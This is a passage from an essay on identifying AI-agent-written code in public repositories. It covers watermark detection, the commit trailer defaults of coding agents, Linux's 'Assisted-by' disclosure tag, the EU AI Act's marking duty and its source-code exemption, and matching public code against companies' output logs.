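A detector can do better if it ignores tokens that had no alternative. In this example, it would need only about 360 tokens of code, 72 of which had alternatives. But to identify which tokens to ignore, it would have to run a language model over the code and estimate how predictable each token was.

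Many free choices in code are names, comments and layout, which developers often change. The last row of the table assumes that renaming and reformatting replace half of the free choices with choices unrelated to the key. Many projects run an automatic formatter before every commit, so developers can weaken a watermark without meaning to. In this design, replacing a token can also change whether the next one counts as green.

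Repetition causes false alarms because a common line that happens to contain many green tokens will contain them in every human-written file that uses it. The detector should therefore count each repeated sequence only once, which leaves even less evidence in repetitive code.

Watermarking also requires the cooperation of the model's developer, who holds the key. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. A watermark could still help test whether later models learn from agent-written code. If a competitor's model started producing the same surplus of green tokens, it would probably have been trained on watermarked output, though that output might not have come from public code.

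### Defaults of the main coding agents

Few people label agent-written code by hand. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they found about 1,900 uses of the label "ai-generated" and 2.3 million of the label "codex". Software probably added most of the "codex" labels, so the agents' default settings largely determine how much agent-written code is marked.

By default, Claude Code adds a trailer to its commits and a line to the description of each pull request. According to VelvetShark, commits from cloud sessions also get a link to the session. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* explains that an organisation can fix settings centrally so that its developers can't override them. An employer could use this to require the trailer or remove it everywhere.

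Codex had the opposite default in spring 2026. OpenAI's *Config basics* listed Codex's own commits and trailers as an experimental feature that was off unless the user enabled it. Users can also change the name in the trailer, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* uses a person's name, "Jane Doe", as its example. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) shows how to record Codex as the author of its commits.

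A careless default can also label human code as AI-written. In March 2026, Microsoft added an option to its editor VS Code to name Copilot as co-author when a commit included AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the option was off at first, but after a change in April, the editor added the co-author line even to commits written without Copilot. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints. A filter that uses these lines to exclude AI-written code would also remove some human code from that period.

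### Disclosure rules in Linux

Linux asks contributors to disclose AI use. A proposal from December 2025, *[PATCH] README*, introduced an "Assisted-by" tag that gives the agent's name and the model's version. The policy took effect with Linux 7.0 in 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, did not commit to enforcing it.

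In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change by Christian Brauner that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting changes, and Corbet asked whether the shorter form would stop this. By September, *AI Coding Assistants*, in a developer's copy of the Linux kernel documentation, contained the shorter tag.

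The shorter tag is enough to separate AI-assisted changes from others, but not to exclude one company's code or compare successive models. Another kernel developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested listing what the model did, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would help a corpus builder distinguish generated code from code that a person wrote based on an AI's design.

Linux also requires a person to add a "Signed-off-by" line and take responsibility for reviewing all AI-generated code. Agents must not add this line. The line is a written declaration, not a cryptographic signature. It identifies who is accountable but doesn't prove that they read the code.

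Rules elsewhere vary, and some projects in Zarzycki's census forbid agents to name themselves.

### The European Union's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required AI providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Tietze had mentioned the Act as a reason to identify Codex's commits, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that the requirement doesn't cover source code.

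The exemption comes from guidelines that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. According to *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines define source code broadly but are not binding. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed deadlines but not this exemption. Providers of systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

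Conventus Law read the draft guidelines as exempting comments inside code but not a separate README. If that reading also holds for the final version, an agent's provider might have to mark filedrop's README but not its server code. AGENTS.md is harder to classify because it instructs software in text that people can read.

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice describing how providers can comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), signatories must watermark plain text of more than 200 tokens, even though detection is less reliable in text than in other media. Documents that can carry metadata, such as PDFs, also need signed metadata. Logs of a model's output can supplement these marks but not replace them. A Markdown README would probably count as plain text and so need only the watermark.

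The AI system's provider, not filedrop's owner, must add these marks. Sites that only distribute other people's content don't have to label it, but William Fry, another law firm, reports that the guidelines encourage them to preserve existing marks. GitHub could preserve the marks in READMEs and still be unable to tell who wrote the code beside them.

### Who pays for labels and who benefits

Labelling takes the developer little effort, but the developer bears most of the risk. VelvetShark mentions that developers may not want the trailer because of contribution rules at work, having to explain it to colleagues or wanting to be the sole author. A maintainer may also review a labelled change more strictly than an unlabelled one of the same quality, so a developer who hides the agent's involvement may get an easier review than one who discloses it.

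Many of the benefits of labeling agent-written code go to others besides the agent's maker. Researchers can measure agent use, and AI companies, including the maker's competitors, can build cleaner corpora. The maker gets publicity from a commit trailer that names its product, but little more from a detailed record of which lines the agent wrote and which a human edited. This may help explain why trailers are common and line-level records are not.

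Using labels to select training data could discourage labelling. A maintainer who wants future models to know how to use a new library has a reason to remove the trailer if corpus builders delete all labelled code, but much less reason if they keep labelled code that passes good tests. Developers who don't want models to train on their work might instead label human code as AI-written.

Employers have a stronger reason to keep detailed records, which help them investigate faults and audit their agents, but these records may stay inside the company. A public project could start by recording only which model wrote the code, which lines it wrote, and the tests. It would not have to publish the prompts, which may contain passwords or customers' data.

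### Matching public code against output logs

AI companies could identify some unlabelled agent-written code by comparing public files with what their models wrote. Cursor already does this on a small scale. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a Cursor dashboard for business customers that uses a signature for each changed line to estimate the share of committed lines written by AI.

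Storage would probably not prevent a company from doing the same for public code. The company could keep an eight-byte fingerprint of each line instead of the code itself. If its agents wrote a billion lines a day, the fingerprints would take up about 2.9 terabytes a year, less than a fifth of the size of The Stack v3's training set.

Interpreting the matches is harder. A line such as `return None` appears in many human-written files, so the company would have to look for longer sequences of unusual lines. Renaming a variable would break an exact match, and looser matching would find more human code that only looks similar. Agents also repeat human code when they rewrite an existing file, so the company would have to record which lines the agent had read and check that the agent's output was older than the first public copy.

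Privacy is a larger obstacle. A match could link an anonymous public project to a paying customer's account, or reveal that an employee had published private company code. Fingerprints alone don't prevent this, because anyone with access to them can guess a text and check whether its fingerprint is there. A company could reduce the risk by computing the fingerprints with a secret key, storing them without account details and deleting them after a fixed period. It would still need permission to use customers' sessions this way, and some customers may not allow it to keep any logs. Git-ai's version for individuals keeps transcripts on the user's computer, where the model's developer couldn't use them for matching.

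GitHub is unusually well placed to try this because it runs Copilot and hosts the published code, but it could identify only output that it had logged. Other companies would have to share fingerprints of their agents' output or answer queries about individual files. Such a query service could expose people who had good reasons not to disclose their use of AI, so it might return only totals for a large set of files.

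### Uses for incomplete labels

Even incomplete labels can help reduce the agent share. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, if 60% of the agents' files had reliable labels, removing those files would lower the share from 40% to 21% without discarding any files written entirely by people.

Two incomplete sources can also help to estimate how much code neither has found. Suppose researchers sample 10,000 recent files. Trailers identify 1,200 of them as the work of one company's agent, the company's logs identify 1,000, and 400 appear in both groups. If the two methods are independent, the estimated total is

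1,200 × 1,000 / 400 = 3,000,

although together they found only 1,800. The methods may not be independent, however. Developers who remove trailers may also edit the code more heavily, which would make it harder to match. The true total would then be higher than 3,000.

Audits don't need complete labels either. Researchers could test 1,000 labelled file servers and 1,000 from before coding agents existed for the unsafe path check. If they found it in 30% of the agents' servers and 10% of the older ones, sampling error would be about three percentage points for the agents and two for the older group. These rates could replace the invented starting values in the recursion. Trailers that name the model would also let researchers repeat the audit for each new version. But the results would apply only to labelled code, which may come from different kinds of developers and projects. Vaughan shows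 how a team can switch Codex's trailer on for automated work and off for exploratory work, for example. <br>

Labelled files can also help train detectors, and Robbes and colleagues provide sample datasets of agents' traces for researchers. Human examples are harder to choose because recent unlabelled code may come from an agent, while older code uses older libraries. A detector trained on new agent code and old human code might therefore learn to recognise a file's age instead of its author. Developers could reduce this problem by comparing files that use the same library versions.
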